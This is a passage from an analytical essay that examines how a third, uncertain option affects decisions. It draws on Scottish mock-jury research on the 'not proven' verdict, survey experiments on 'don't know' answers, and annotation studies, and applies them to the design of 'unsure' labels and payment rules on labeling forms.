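Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, objects that these cases were not typical. With three verdicts available, 19% of the mock juries convicted in the rape trial and 6% in the assault trial. In Scottish courts in 2018–19, the conviction rate was 47% for rape and 66% for attempted murder and serious assault. Lorimer suspects that the researchers balanced the evidence around the standard for civil cases, in which a claim need only be more likely true than not. In a finely balanced criminal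 case, jurors should instead be unsure whether guilt has been proved beyond reasonable doubt.

This objection is more a reason to expect a smaller effect than to doubt that there is one. Jurors who find a case easy have little reason to want a middle verdict, so adding one should change verdicts less in a court that hears mostly clear cases than it did in the experiments. An "uncertain" option should likewise have less effect in a grading project with mostly clear items.

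Hope and colleagues tested this directly in their assault case. They gave 142 people, in 28 small juries, one of three versions of the case, with weak, moderate or strong evidence against the accused. "Not proven" significantly reduced convictions only when the evidence was moderate, which is when a careful judge would have most use for an "uncertain" label. But only about 24 people judged each version with each set of verdicts, so the study could have missed a real fall in convictions when the evidence was weak or strong.

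The experiments can't show whether the convictions that disappeared were mistaken, because the mock cases have no established truth to compare verdicts with. Jackson and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to say what the correct conviction rate is even for real trials.

Rape trials are the most disputed case, because campaigners blamed "not proven" for low conviction rates. In the Scottish Government study, the share of jurors who favored guilty after deliberating was 7 points lower in the rape trial when "not proven" was available (30% against 37%) and 12 points lower in the assault trial (13% against 25%). Only the assault difference was statistically significant. But the two differences are only five points apart, well within the range of chance for groups of about 215 jurors, so the results don't show that the verdict matters for assault and not for rape.

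Curley, Lages and colleagues (2024), in *Rape Myths and Verdict Systems*, later showed the same rape film to a new group of people online. Of the 60 people given two verdicts to choose from, 28 convicted, compared with 23 of the 55 given three. The researchers found no significant difference, but with groups this small, the result is compatible with the third verdict lowering the conviction rate by as much as 23 percentage points or raising it by as much as 13.

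### From jurors to juries

Most of the experiments recorded only individual verdicts, but in real cases jurors decide as a group. In the Scottish Government study, jurors deliberated for up to 90 minutes and wrote down which verdict they favored before and after. Half of the 64 juries could choose from three verdicts. The juries also differed in size (12 or 15 jurors) and in whether a verdict required a simple majority or unanimity.

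| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors favoring guilty before deliberation | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors favoring guilty after deliberation | 31% | 22% |
| Juries that convicted | 3 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Juries that acquitted | 24 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Juries that reached no verdict | 5 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

Jurors with and without the "not proven" option already differed before deliberation, and deliberation barely narrowed the gap. Yet the juries with the option returned one more conviction than the juries without it.

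A change in individual opinions alters a jury's verdict only if it moves the jury across the required majority. In this study, 51 of the 64 juries began with most members favoring acquittal, so a shift away from guilty could have prevented few convictions.

A simple calculation shows how little 64 juries can reveal. Suppose that 15 jurors vote on their first impressions, independently of one another, and that eight votes convict. Voting on first impressions is a reasonable assumption, because 30 of the 32 juries that needed only a simple majority returned the verdict that most of their members had favored at the start. If each juror votes guilty with probability p, then

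P(conviction) = Σ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 8 to 15

Here k is the number of guilty votes, and C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of 15. If p falls from 0.38 to 0.28, the jury's chance of convicting falls from about 17% to about 3%. A ten-point fall among jurors could thus remove four fifths of jury convictions. But with 32 juries in each group, that would mean about five convictions against one, a difference that a statistical test could not distinguish from chance. The three and four convictions in the study don't support the prediction, but they are too few to refute it.

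Chalmers and colleagues, who were on the research team, conclude that the study indicates which way jury verdicts would move without "not proven", but not how far.

The way votes are combined also explains why Scotland raised the required majority when it abolished the verdict. In *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the justice secretary (Constance, 2024) gives the example of a jury with seven votes for guilty, five for not guilty and three for not proven. Under the old rules, that jury acquitted. With only two verdicts and the same majority, it would convict if even one of the three "not proven" jurors voted guilty. Constance cited the jury study and the meta-analysis as evidence that abolition would increase convictions in close cases, and proposed a larger majority as a safeguard.

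In the calculation above, a two-verdict jury that needs ten votes convicts about 2% of the time, slightly less often than a three-verdict jury that needs eight. In such cases, requiring a larger majority could more than cancel the effect of abolishing "not proven". Because both changes took effect on the same day, simply comparing conviction rates before and after 2026 cannot show the effect of abolition alone.

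### Where the "not proven" votes came from

Before deliberating, 28% of the Scottish Government jurors with three verdicts favored guilty, 23% not guilty and 50% not proven (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Among those with two verdicts, 38% favored guilty and 62% not guilty. If "not proven" had taken votes from both in proportion, about 19% would have remained for guilty and 31% for not guilty, so it took a disproportionate share from not guilty. Assuming that nobody moved from not guilty to guilty, about one in five of the "not proven" jurors would otherwise have favored guilty, and the rest not guilty.

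The ten trials together show the same imbalance. Jackson and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.12 for "not guilty" verdicts (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.23), compared with 0.59 for convictions. "Not proven" mostly replaced "not guilty", the verdict it resembled, as the similarity effect predicts, whereas a simple decoy effect would have made "not guilty" more popular.

Adding "not proven" also changed what "not guilty" meant to jurors. In the Scottish Government study, jurors who chose "not proven" tended to say that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or that they could not decide between two accounts. Those who chose "not guilty" instead tended to say that the accused was innocent or that a witness had not told the truth. When jurors have only two verdicts, "not guilty" has to cover both kinds of reason.

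Some jurors used the "not proven" verdict to send a message. Chalmers and colleagues quote one who reluctantly supported it in the rape trial but said of the accuser, "I definitely believe her". Another juror thought that people who receive this verdict escape punishment, "but in their mind they know".

Misunderstandings may have contributed to the fall in convictions. Some jurors believed that prosecutors could retry a person after "not proven" but not after "not guilty", which would make "not proven" seem the less serious mistake if the accused is guilty. Beliefs about stigma could have a similar effect. Curley and colleagues (2019) report that 92% of the participants in Hope's experiments expected "not proven" to stigmatize the accused.

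Jurors with three verdicts do not seem to think the accused less likely to be guilty than jurors with two do. In the 2019 homicide study, listeners marked their belief in guilt on a line 11 times during each case, and the marks were added up. The average total was 82.9 out of a possible 154 with two verdicts and 80.8 with three, a difference well within what chance could produce. Hope and colleagues also found no significant difference in estimates of guilt. Neither study could rule out a small change in belief, but the results suggest that adding the third verdict mainly changed which verdict jurors chose for a given level of belief.

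### The number of labels or the words on them

Convictions may have fallen because the words "not proven" reminded jurors of the standard of proof, and not because jurors had more verdicts to choose from. In 2022, Curley and colleagues tested this with a third group, who could choose only between "proven" and "not proven". If only the number of verdicts mattered, these jurors should have convicted about as often as those who chose between "guilty" and "not guilty".

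Only 20 of the 70 participants (29%) who chose between proven and not proven convicted, compared with 59% of those who chose between guilty and not guilty and 35% of those given the three Scottish verdicts. The difference between 29% and 35% was not significant. Changing the wording therefore lowered the conviction rate at least as much as the fall seen with the third verdict.

This result matters most for applying the jury findings elsewhere. If convictions fell because the word "proven" reminded jurors of who has to prove what, there is no reason to expect the same effect from a label such as "can't tell", which contains no such reminder. But the experiment doesn't establish that the reminder caused the fall, because it replaced "guilty" as well as "not guilty". Some jurors may have convicted less often because they disliked the word "proven" as a label for a murderer, and 163 of the 227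 participants said they preferred "guilty" as the word for a conviction. A cleaner test would add a neutral third option, such as "undecided", to "guilty" and "not guilty".

The participants' stated thresholds do not fit the reminder account. When asked how certain they would have to be, they gave a median answer of 99% for "guilty" and 95% for "proven". By those thresholds, they should have convicted more often when the label was "proven". People may be poor at describing the threshold they apply.

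Ordinary instructions about the standard of proof do not remove the difference either. In both filmed studies, the judge gave jurors legal directions whether or not they could return a "not proven" verdict, and the difference still appeared. But despite these directions, some jurors in the Scottish Government study thought that the accused had to prove his innocence, so better explanations might still narrow the difference.

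The 2024 rape study also casts doubt on whether the word "proven" generally affects jurors' verdicts. A third group judged three statements separately: that penetration took place, that the woman did not consent, and that the accused knew this. Jurors convicted only if they found all three "proven", and 26 of 65 (40%) did so. The conviction rates in the other two groups were close to this, at 47% with two verdicts and 42% with three.

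### The same votes under different counting rules

"Not proven" legally counts as an acquittal, so the natural measure is the guilty share of all verdicts. An "uncertain" label has no fixed meaning, so whoever reports the results must choose a rule for counting it. The next table applies three rules to the jurors' individual verdicts. Splitting counts half of the "not proven" votes as guilty, and dropping leaves them out of the total.

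| Jurors | Guilty with two verdicts | Three verdicts, "not proven" as acquittal | Three verdicts, "not proven" split | Three verdicts, "not proven" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, before deliberation | 38% | 28% | about 53% | about 55% |
| Scottish Government, after deliberation | 31% | 22% | about 54% | about 61% |
| Curley and colleagues (2019), first verdicts | 39% | 28% | 55% | 60% |
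| Curley and colleagues (2022) | 59% | 35% | 65% | 88% |

In every row, the third verdict lowers the guilty share if "not proven" counts as an acquittal and raises it under the other two rules. For jurors before deliberation, a report that dropped "not proven" would show the guilty share rising from 38% to 55%, even though the share of jurors who wanted to convict had fallen by ten points.

Dropping the "not proven" verdicts has this effect because so many jurors choose "not proven" instead of "not guilty". In the 2022 murder film, 28 of the 79 jurors who could choose among three verdicts chose "guilty" and only 4 chose "not guilty", so nearly nine tenths of the verdicts that remain are convictions.

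Splitting the "not proven" votes evenly also misrepresents them because it assumes that half of those jurors would otherwise have convicted. Comparison with the two-verdict group suggests that the share before deliberation was about one in five, or about two in five for the murder film. Because the share varies from case to case, estimating the result of a forced choice requires a second group that actually made one.

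### Middle verdicts that convict

Juries in many countries have another middle option, which is to convict of a lesser offense such as manslaughter. Unlike "not proven", this verdict has its own legal consequence. According to a summary by Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018), jurors in Vidmar's 1972 experiment seldom acquitted when they could choose at least one moderately severe charge, and acquitted more often when the only charge was serious.

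Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky found a related effect with homicide charges. People chose a charge more often when it stood between a harsher and a milder one than when it was the harshest or mildest option.

Smithson and colleagues compared the two kinds of middle verdict in a single murder case. Besides murder and "not guilty", some participants could choose "not proven" and others "guilty of manslaughter". According to Curley and colleagues' summary, each added option seemed to reduce both murder convictions and "not guilty" verdicts. A vote that moved from "not guilty" to "not proven" was still an acquittal, but one that moved to manslaughter became a conviction.

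Deliberation and instructions can change this effect too. Koch and Devine (1999), in *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge*, had 49 small juries of students read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and deliberate to a unanimous verdict. Juries with a lesser charge convicted more often overall, but only when nobody had defined "reasonable doubt" for them. Jurors' individual preferences before deliberation differed from this pattern in several respects, so they would have been poor predictors of the juries' verdicts.

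An "uncertain" label in a grading system acts like a "not proven" verdict if the system releases the output anyway. If the system holds the output back until someone has checked it, the label carries a penalty, as a manslaughter verdict does, and graders who would have passed a doubtful output may choose it instead. The number of fails could then drop while the number of outputs held back rises.

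## Survey questions with and without "don't know"

Survey researchers have tested the "don't know" option in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Many more people say they don't know when they can see that option, but the balance between the other answers usually stays about the same. In the mock trials that balance did change, because most of the votes for "not proven" came from "not guilty".

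### Ways of offering a non-answer

In the standard method, an interviewer reads out only the definite answers and records "don't know" if the respondent volunteers it. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes two methods that invite such answers more openly. A quasi-filter adds "no opinion" to the listed answers. A full filter is a separate question, asked first, about whether the respondent has an opinion. The table adapts a question from the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American adults.

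| Form | Question | What people without an opinion can do |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered "don't know" | Do local courts treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough? | Say so unprompted |
| Quasi-filter in the question | Do local courts treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough, or don't you know enough to say? | Choose the last answer |
| Listed option | The first question, with "don't know" printed under the two answers | Tick "don't know" |
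| Full filter | Do you have an opinion about how local courts treat criminals? If so, are they too harsh or not harsh enough? | Answer "no" and move on |
| Middle position | Do local courts treat criminals too harshly, not harshly enough, or about right? | Volunteer "don't know", or settle for "about right" |
| Forced choice | The first question, on a web page that will not advance without an answer | Guess |

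An online survey has no interviewer to hear a volunteered "don't know", so designers often let people skip questions instead, but hardly anyone does. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) told all their American participants that they could skip. Those who saw only "support" and "oppose" skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Those who also saw "don't know" chose it or skipped on 2,868 of 19,240, or 15%.

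In a Dutch experiment, people gave no opinion far more often when "don't know" was in the list of answers, and mentioning it in the question as well made little further difference. *Public opinion without opinions* (van de Maat, 2019) reports that 5,728 members of a research panel answered 14 questions in one of four forms, one of which required an answer. In the other three, respondents gave no opinion 16% of the time when both the question and the list of answers mentioned "don't know", 14% when only the list did, and 1% when they could only skip the question.

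Full filters gave less consistent results. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran the best-known American experiments in the 1970s, typically found that a full filter raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a second experiment, van de Maat gave seven versions of a questionnaire to 29,333 members of a Dutch news program's panel. A filter question produced 6% or 7% non-answers, depending on its wording, and a listed "don't know" produced 8%. Using both produced 9% or 11%. The panel members had volunteered for surveys on current affairs and were more educated than the Dutch population as a whole, so they probably had more opinions.

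### The balance between the remaining answers

For surveys, as for convictions, the question is whether "don't know" takes more answers from one side than from the other. Schuman and Presser tested this in split-ballot experiments. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports the results for the courts question in 1974 and 1982. About 740 people answered each form each year, and some volunteered that the courts were "about right".

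| | 1974, standard | 1974, quasi-filter | 1982, standard | 1982, quasi-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Don't know | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| "Not harshly enough" as a share of opinions | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

When "don't know" was added in 1974, the share of all respondents who called the courts too lenient fell by almost 18 points. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose by about one point, well within chance. As Luce's choice rule predicts, "don't know" drew from the other answers roughly in proportion to their shares. In the Scottish mock trials, by contrast, leaving out the "not proven" votes raised the guilty share, probably because "not proven" resembles "not guilty", whereas "don't know" is no closer to "too harshly" than to "not harshly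 enough".

The courts question is typical. Kalton and Schuman report that in most of Schuman and Presser's experiments the filter did not significantly change the balance of opinions, or how opinions varied with people's background. It sometimes changed how strongly two opinions were associated. Krosnick (2002), in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, counts three such changes in more than 20 experiments. The association became stronger in two and weaker in one.

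The Dutch results mostly agree. In the four-form experiment, the majority changed only on questions where opinion was almost evenly split, such as whether to cut welfare benefits. In the seven-form experiment, every two-answer question had the same majority in all seven groups. But answers can shift sizably without changing the majority. Opposition to bringing back the guilder, the old Dutch currency, ranged from 72% to 80% across the groups, and with about 4,000 people in each, chance alone rarely produces an eight-point spread. The groups also differed slightly in age and sex, so the form of the question may not be the cause.

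### "Don't know" as a remedy for invented opinions

Many survey designers offer "don't know" because they believe that people otherwise make up opinions. The political scientist Philip Converse gave this idea its best-known form. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) recounts how Converse studied Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, yet the overall balance of opinion hardly changed. The answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958, which would be odd if people had been gradually changing their minds.

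Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest picked an answer at random each time. If a share g of respondents guess between two answers, half of them will change sides between two interviews, so g is twice the share who switch. If 20% switch, 40% are guessing. Anyone who switches must be a guesser under this model, so switchers' second answers should not help predict their third. This prediction was almost exactly right for a question about power and housing, and close for the others.

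Later researchers blamed the questions more than the people. According to Smith, Christopher Achen concluded from the same interviews that most of the instability came from poor measurement, and Robert Erikson rejected the literal version of Converse's model. Smith argues that no sharp line separates having an opinion from having none, because many people have weak or confused thoughts about an issue.

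Some people almost certainly invent opinions. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws so obscure that few respondents, if any, could have heard of them. About 30% gave an opinion anyway, but 10% or fewer did when the question had a quasi-filter. Smith also describes a study in which 62% to 83% of people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still took a position on it.

How far guessing distorts a result depends on how one-sided opinion is. If a share s of the people with real opinions support a policy, and a share g of all respondents guess, then

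observed support = (1 − g)s + g/2

If real support is s and a share g of respondents guess, the guesses move the result toward 50% by g(s − ½). With real support at 60% and a fifth of respondents guessing, the survey shows 58%. Because this shift is small when opinion is fairly even, a balance that stays the same after "don't know" is added is then only weak evidence against guessing.

Opinion on the courts question was lopsided enough that random guessing would have noticeably changed the results. In 1974, the quasi-filter led an extra 22% of respondents to say "don't know". If all of them had guessed evenly on the standard form, "not harshly enough" would have made up about 77% of the opinions there, but it made up 84%. Subtracting one form's results from the other's suggests that about 79% of these people chose "not harshly enough" when they had no "don't know" option, nearly the same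 share as among other respondents. They were not choosing at random, though they may only have been repeating a common impression of the courts.

### "Don't know" as a way to avoid effort

The opposing view is that "don't know" lets people avoid the work of forming an answer they could have given, which is called satisficing. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) provides the main evidence. It analyzed nine experiments within three household surveys, conducted around 1990 in person and by telephone. People with little education were the most drawn to the option. People also chose it more often when they answered secretly instead of aloud, when the question came late in the survey, and when they had put little effort into answering.

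Krosnick and colleagues tested whether offering "don't know" improves the remaining answers by removing worthless opinions. They checked whether people gave consistent answers over time, and whether answers changed sensibly when the question changed. Krosnick describes an experiment of the second kind, in which people heard different prices for a program to prevent oil spills and said whether they would pay. Willingness to pay fell as the price rose, and it fell just as much among people without a "no opinion" option as among people with one. If the option had been removing people who guessed at random, the drop should have been smaller without it, because random guessers would have ignored the price.

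Who chooses "don't know" is weaker evidence of satisficing. As Krosnick acknowledges, poorly educated people may choose it because thinking about the question is hard for them or because they really have no opinion. The rise in "don't know" answers late in a survey is better evidence, since people get tired as they go along but do not become more ignorant.

Response times, however, are weak evidence against the idea that people used "don't know" as a shortcut. Van de Maat expected people to finish sooner if they were doing so. Those who saw the option both in the question and in the list took an average of 196 seconds to answer all 14 questions, compared with 181 seconds under forced choice. But the extra wording took time to read, and the difference is only about one second per question. Averages for whole questionnaires also don't show how long people took to give "don't know" answers.

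People have other reasons to give no opinion. Krosnick cites a survey that listed three kinds of non-answer separately. Of these non-answers, 61% were "no opinion", 34% were "not sure" or "it depends", and 5% came from people who had an opinion but did not know how to express it. In another study, interviewers judged that 55% of the people who gave no opinion about energy generation had not understood the question. Krosnick concludes that the vast majority of non-answers do not come from a complete lack of opinion. This overstates the evidence, because lack of opinion or interest was the most common reason in several of the studies he reviews.

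The closest check on these answers comes from a study in which Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg asked people three questions about building nuclear plants and later learned how they had voted in a referendum on the subject. The first question had a "no opinion" option, which 15% chose. The other two did not, and almost everyone answered them. These two answers correctly predicted the vote 94% of the time for people who had given an opinion on the first question, and 76% of the time for people who had chosen "no opinion". The people who chose "no opinion" therefore gave less reliable answers later, but those answers still predicted the vote much better than a coin toss would.

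### Informed and uninformed people

The advice to leave out "don't know" rests largely on interviews from around 1990, and Elkjær and Wlezien tested it online. They registered their predictions in advance and asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half were also offered "don't know", and the share of them who chose it ranged from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth.

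If people choose "don't know" only to save effort (satisficing), those who choose it should have the same opinions on average as everyone else, so offering the option should not change the balance of opinion. If being forced to choose makes people guess, the balance should be closer to 50% without the option. Across the eight policies, the balance was on average one percentage point closer to 50% without the option, a difference that chance could explain. The largest shift was three points, on requiring COVID vaccination.

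People who knew less about politics chose "don't know" more often. The researchers asked five factual questions about politics, and of those who got none or one right, 22.5% chose "don't know" on an average policy, compared with 10.7% of those who got four or five right. On several policies, offering the option also changed the balance of opinion among the least informed, by 5.6 percentage points on an infrastructure law, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. They split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax when "don't know" wasn't offered, but when it was, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. The best-informed people answered almost the same way on these policies with and without the option.

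So the form of the question can change how far apart two groups seem. On infrastructure and abortion, it changed which group appeared more supportive. But the predicted pattern was absent on three of the eight policies, and the least informed respondents made up only 18% of the sample, so the size of each shift is uncertain.

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answer at random when they can't say it. The estimate is 73% for the least informed and 4% for the best informed. They assume that the rest of the people who would have said "don't know" have the same opinions, on average, as people who give an opinion even when "don't know" is offered. If 15% of people would choose "don't know" and 37% of them guess, about one answer in 18 is random. When support is near 68%, as it was on average here, those random answers shift it by only one point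 under the formula above.

Both accounts can therefore be right, but about different people. Someone who knows the subject and picks "don't know" is probably saving effort, while someone who knows little probably has nothing to report. After the survey asked about the estate tax twice, first with "don't know" and then without it, one participant complained and wanted the second answer treated as "forced and therefore invalid".

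The option may also affect people who don't choose it. Those who could have said "don't know" but gave an opinion were surer of their answers than people without the option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This could be only because the unsure people had chosen "don't know". In an earlier experiment by McKee McClendon, which Krosnick describes, people who had seen a "no opinion" option instead reported feeling less strongly about the issues. They remained more tentative on later questions that lacked the option, and more of them chose compromise answers, such as that the state and federal governments were equally responsible for a problem. Jurors who can return "not proven" might similarly become more hesitant to convict.

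### Questions with correct answers

Tests of knowledge resemble grading more closely than opinion questions do, because someone can check the answers. If "don't know" means what it says, people who have to guess instead should do no better than chance. On a true/false test scored as

score = correct answers − wrong answers

blind guessing adds nothing on average, because it produces as many wrong answers as right ones. In a study published in 1929, Dunlap and colleagues had people take such a test twice, once leaving blank whatever they did not know and once guessing. As Krosnick reports, guessing raised their scores. They knew more than they thought they did.

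Other studies found little hidden knowledge. When interviewers pressed people who had answered "don't know" to factual questions about politics, correct and incorrect answers rose by about the same amount, as they would if people were guessing. Elkjær and Wlezien also cite work by Robert Luskin and John Bullock (2011), who concluded that "don't know" on such questions mostly reflects a lack of knowledge.

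Half-formed judgments can still be useful when combined. Penny Visser and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting Ohio elections from polls. One left out voters who said they did not know whom they would choose, and the other counted them as supporting the candidate they leaned toward. Krosnick reports that including these voters gave more accurate forecasts.

### Middle positions

A middle position such as "about right" is an opinion, unlike "don't know." Many more people choose a middle position when the question lists it. Kalton and Schuman report increases of 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments by Presser and Schuman, and of 15 to 49 points in a series by Kalton and colleagues.

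Adding a middle option sometimes changes the balance between the two sides. In Presser and Schuman's experiments with a choice of for, neutral or against, the neutral option drew from each side in proportion to its size, so the balance stayed the same. The balance did change in two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton and colleagues. Adding a middle label may therefore change the ratio of passes to fails.

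Adding a middle position that states an appealing view can also change a result a great deal. In 1974, the General Social Survey asked half of its respondents whether they agreed that most men were better suited emotionally for politics than most women, and 47% did. The other half could also say that men and women were equally suited, or that women were better suited. Schuman and Scott report that only 33% of this group chose men. In 1982, the two versions of the question produced 38% and 24%.

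The middle position may not explain the whole effect, because the second question also dropped the agree/disagree format. People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. In another experiment, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2% of a second group disagreed with the opposite statement. The same tendency could produce more fails if a form asks labelers whether they agree that an output is unsafe.

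People sometimes say "don't know" when a question offers no middle position. Krosnick notes that when Kalton and colleagues asked people whether they knew more or less than others about treating minor ailments, fewer declined to answer if they could say that they knew about the same. Conversely, some people choose the middle position to avoid admitting that they have no opinion, especially if they feel they ought to have one, so middle answers may not all reflect balanced judgments.

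On a grading form, "borderline" is a middle position, while "can't tell" is a non-answer. Suppose a labeler reads a complete medical note and finds that it only partly preserves an emergency instruction. If the only third label is "can't tell", that finding will look like missing evidence. Labelers who have only half a transcript may mark it "borderline" to avoid leaving the item blank if the form has no "can't tell" option.

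### From survey questions to labeling forms

Answering an online survey is much like filling in a labeling form, so findings about how to offer a "don't know" option probably apply to labeling too. Respondents skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, so a skip button is a poor substitute for a visible "can't tell" label. Strong warnings about using the definite labels are also risky. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz found that strongly worded filters led people to expect harder and more extensive follow-up questions, which may deter some who have an opinion. In a study that Krosnick cites, even instructions that stressed the importance of answering every question increased non-answers, perhaps because people became more reluctant to give an answer they were unsure of.

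McClendon's result also matters when comparing a form that offers "can't tell" with one that doesn't. If seeing the option makes people more tentative afterward, a labeler who has used the first form may judge later items differently even on the second. In that case, each labeler should use only one of the forms.

The steady balance between opinions in surveys is a poor guide to the balance between passes and fails. A survey answer has no consequence for a particular person or product, whereas a fail may block an output and require a written reason. Labelers therefore have more reason to swap a fail for "can't tell" than respondents have to swap an opinion for "don't know". Graders may also have to judge from half a transcript, while survey respondents don't usually lack evidence in this way.

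The greatest difference between opinion surveys and labeling is that most opinions have no correct answer, so survey researchers had to judge the quality of answers indirectly, for example by whether people repeated them two months later. That test isn't enough for labeling, because a labeler can give the same wrong answer every time. If a team has reliable answers for some items, it can directly check how accurate forced choices are on the items that labelers would rather leave undecided.

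The nuclear power study shows what such a check might reveal. Suppose labelers would call 150 of 1,000 items uncertain, and that under forced choice they get 76% of those and 94% of the other 850 right. Letting them answer "uncertain" would prevent 36 wrong labels and give up 114 correct ones. If nobody reviewed the 150 items, this would be worthwhile only if a wrong label did more than about four times as much harm as a missing one (150 missing labels against 36 wrong ones). If a reviewer could label them all correctly, the team would avoid the 36 errors without losing the 114 correct labels.

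## Giving human labelers an "unsure" option

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that gives some labelers a form with "unsure" and others the same form without it, and compares how often each group gives the adverse label. Designers of labeling forms therefore have to rely on experiments that changed other parts of the form, and on theories of how labelers respond to payment.

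### Whether to offer it

Small changes to a form can move the rate of adverse labels by several percentage points. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American labelers to one of five forms for judging whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every form used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three labelers judged each tweet on each form.

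| Form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, "select all that apply" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

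Labelers used both the hate speech and offensive language labels least often on the single screen. Some may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common form in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Labelers found less hate speech when that question came second, and those who went through their tweets twice found less offensive language on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired.

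The experiment can't show which rates are right, because the tweets have no agreed correct labels. But models that the researchers trained on the single-screen labels were slightly worse at predicting offensive language. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and non-offensive tweets) was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for models trained on labels from the other forms.

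None of the five forms included an "unsure" option. Splitting one screen into two raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by seven percentage points, so a fair test of "unsure" must keep the screens and question order the same.

One alternative to "unsure" is to ask for a confidence score with each label, but this may also change the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven AI models using 12 task designs. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by 1.0 point. The models were also more sensitive to the design than people were. The standard deviation of the share of adverse labels was about 5.7 points across the models' designs, compared with about 3 points across the five forms given to people.

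Labelers who have an "unsure" option seem to use it mostly on hard items. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of labelers used "unsure" at least once on an image of ordinary handwriting, compared with 42% on an image that a program had made by blending two digits. The researchers state that an "unsure" option does not encourage satisficing (settling for an easy answer), but their experiment did not test this because every labeler had the option. The household surveys that Krosnick and colleagues analyzed suggest that it does.

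There is some evidence that letting labelers say they are unsure improves the quality of their labels. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) reports that experiments by Zhong and colleagues (2015) found this improvement. The option should also be as visible as it has to be in surveys. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) compared two ways of labeling how one piece of text relates to another. The combined results included every type of relation in the scheme when labelers had to choose from fixed options, but half of the types never appeared when labelers could answer freely.

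### How to word it

The word "unsure" describes the labeler's state of mind, unlike "can't tell from this record," which describes the item. A careful labeler who sees that a recording stops two minutes early may be certain that the evidence is incomplete, and may therefore reject "unsure" and guess.

Even "can't tell" does not fit every doubtful item. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) note in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* that vagueness can also leave a task without a single correct answer. A labeler who has the whole transcript but finds the line between pass and fail unclear needs a label such as "pass and fail are both reasonable".

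Pavlovic and colleagues gave no examples of when to choose "unsure", because they wanted to see how people's own judgments varied. A team that will act on the labels should define the option. An instruction might read, "Choose 'can't tell' only if the part of the record you need is missing." *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) supports this advice in general terms. In its experiment, 307 labelers received full rules, incomplete rules or only broad standards. Clear rules improved performance, and so did higher pay.

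### Whether to require a reason

Unless labelers give a reason for choosing "unsure", the team can't tell whether an item needs more evidence, a better rubric or a specialist. A short list of reasons would usually be enough: "part of the record is missing", "both labels are reasonable" and "I don't know enough about this subject". Labelers can choose one with a click, and the team can route each item accordingly.

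Every label should take about the same effort. Labelers can use "unsure" as a shortcut if only "fail" needs a written explanation, as the satisficing account predicts, and they will guess if only "unsure" needs one. Payment per item makes guessing more tempting, because spending ten extra seconds on a reason for a 40-second item cuts the labeler's hourly earnings on that item by a fifth. A team could avoid both problems by asking for one click of explanation with every label, such as marking the relevant passage for "pass" or "fail" and picking a reason for "unsure".

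### What to pay for it

Labelers will guess if "unsure" pays nothing, but if it pays as much as a definite label, they can earn the full amount by marking every item "unsure". *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that avoids both problems. The team collecting the labels mixes in check items, whose correct labels it already knows, and bases the payment on those. It picks a threshold T, the confidence below which it wants labelers to choose "unsure". The payment starts at a fixed amount. Each correct answer on a check item multiplies it by 1/T, each "unsure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

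Suppose the team sets T at 80%, uses three check items and starts the payment at 64 cents. Each correct answer then multiplies the payment by 1.25.

| Answers on the three check items | Payment |
|---|---|
| Three "unsure" | 64 cents |
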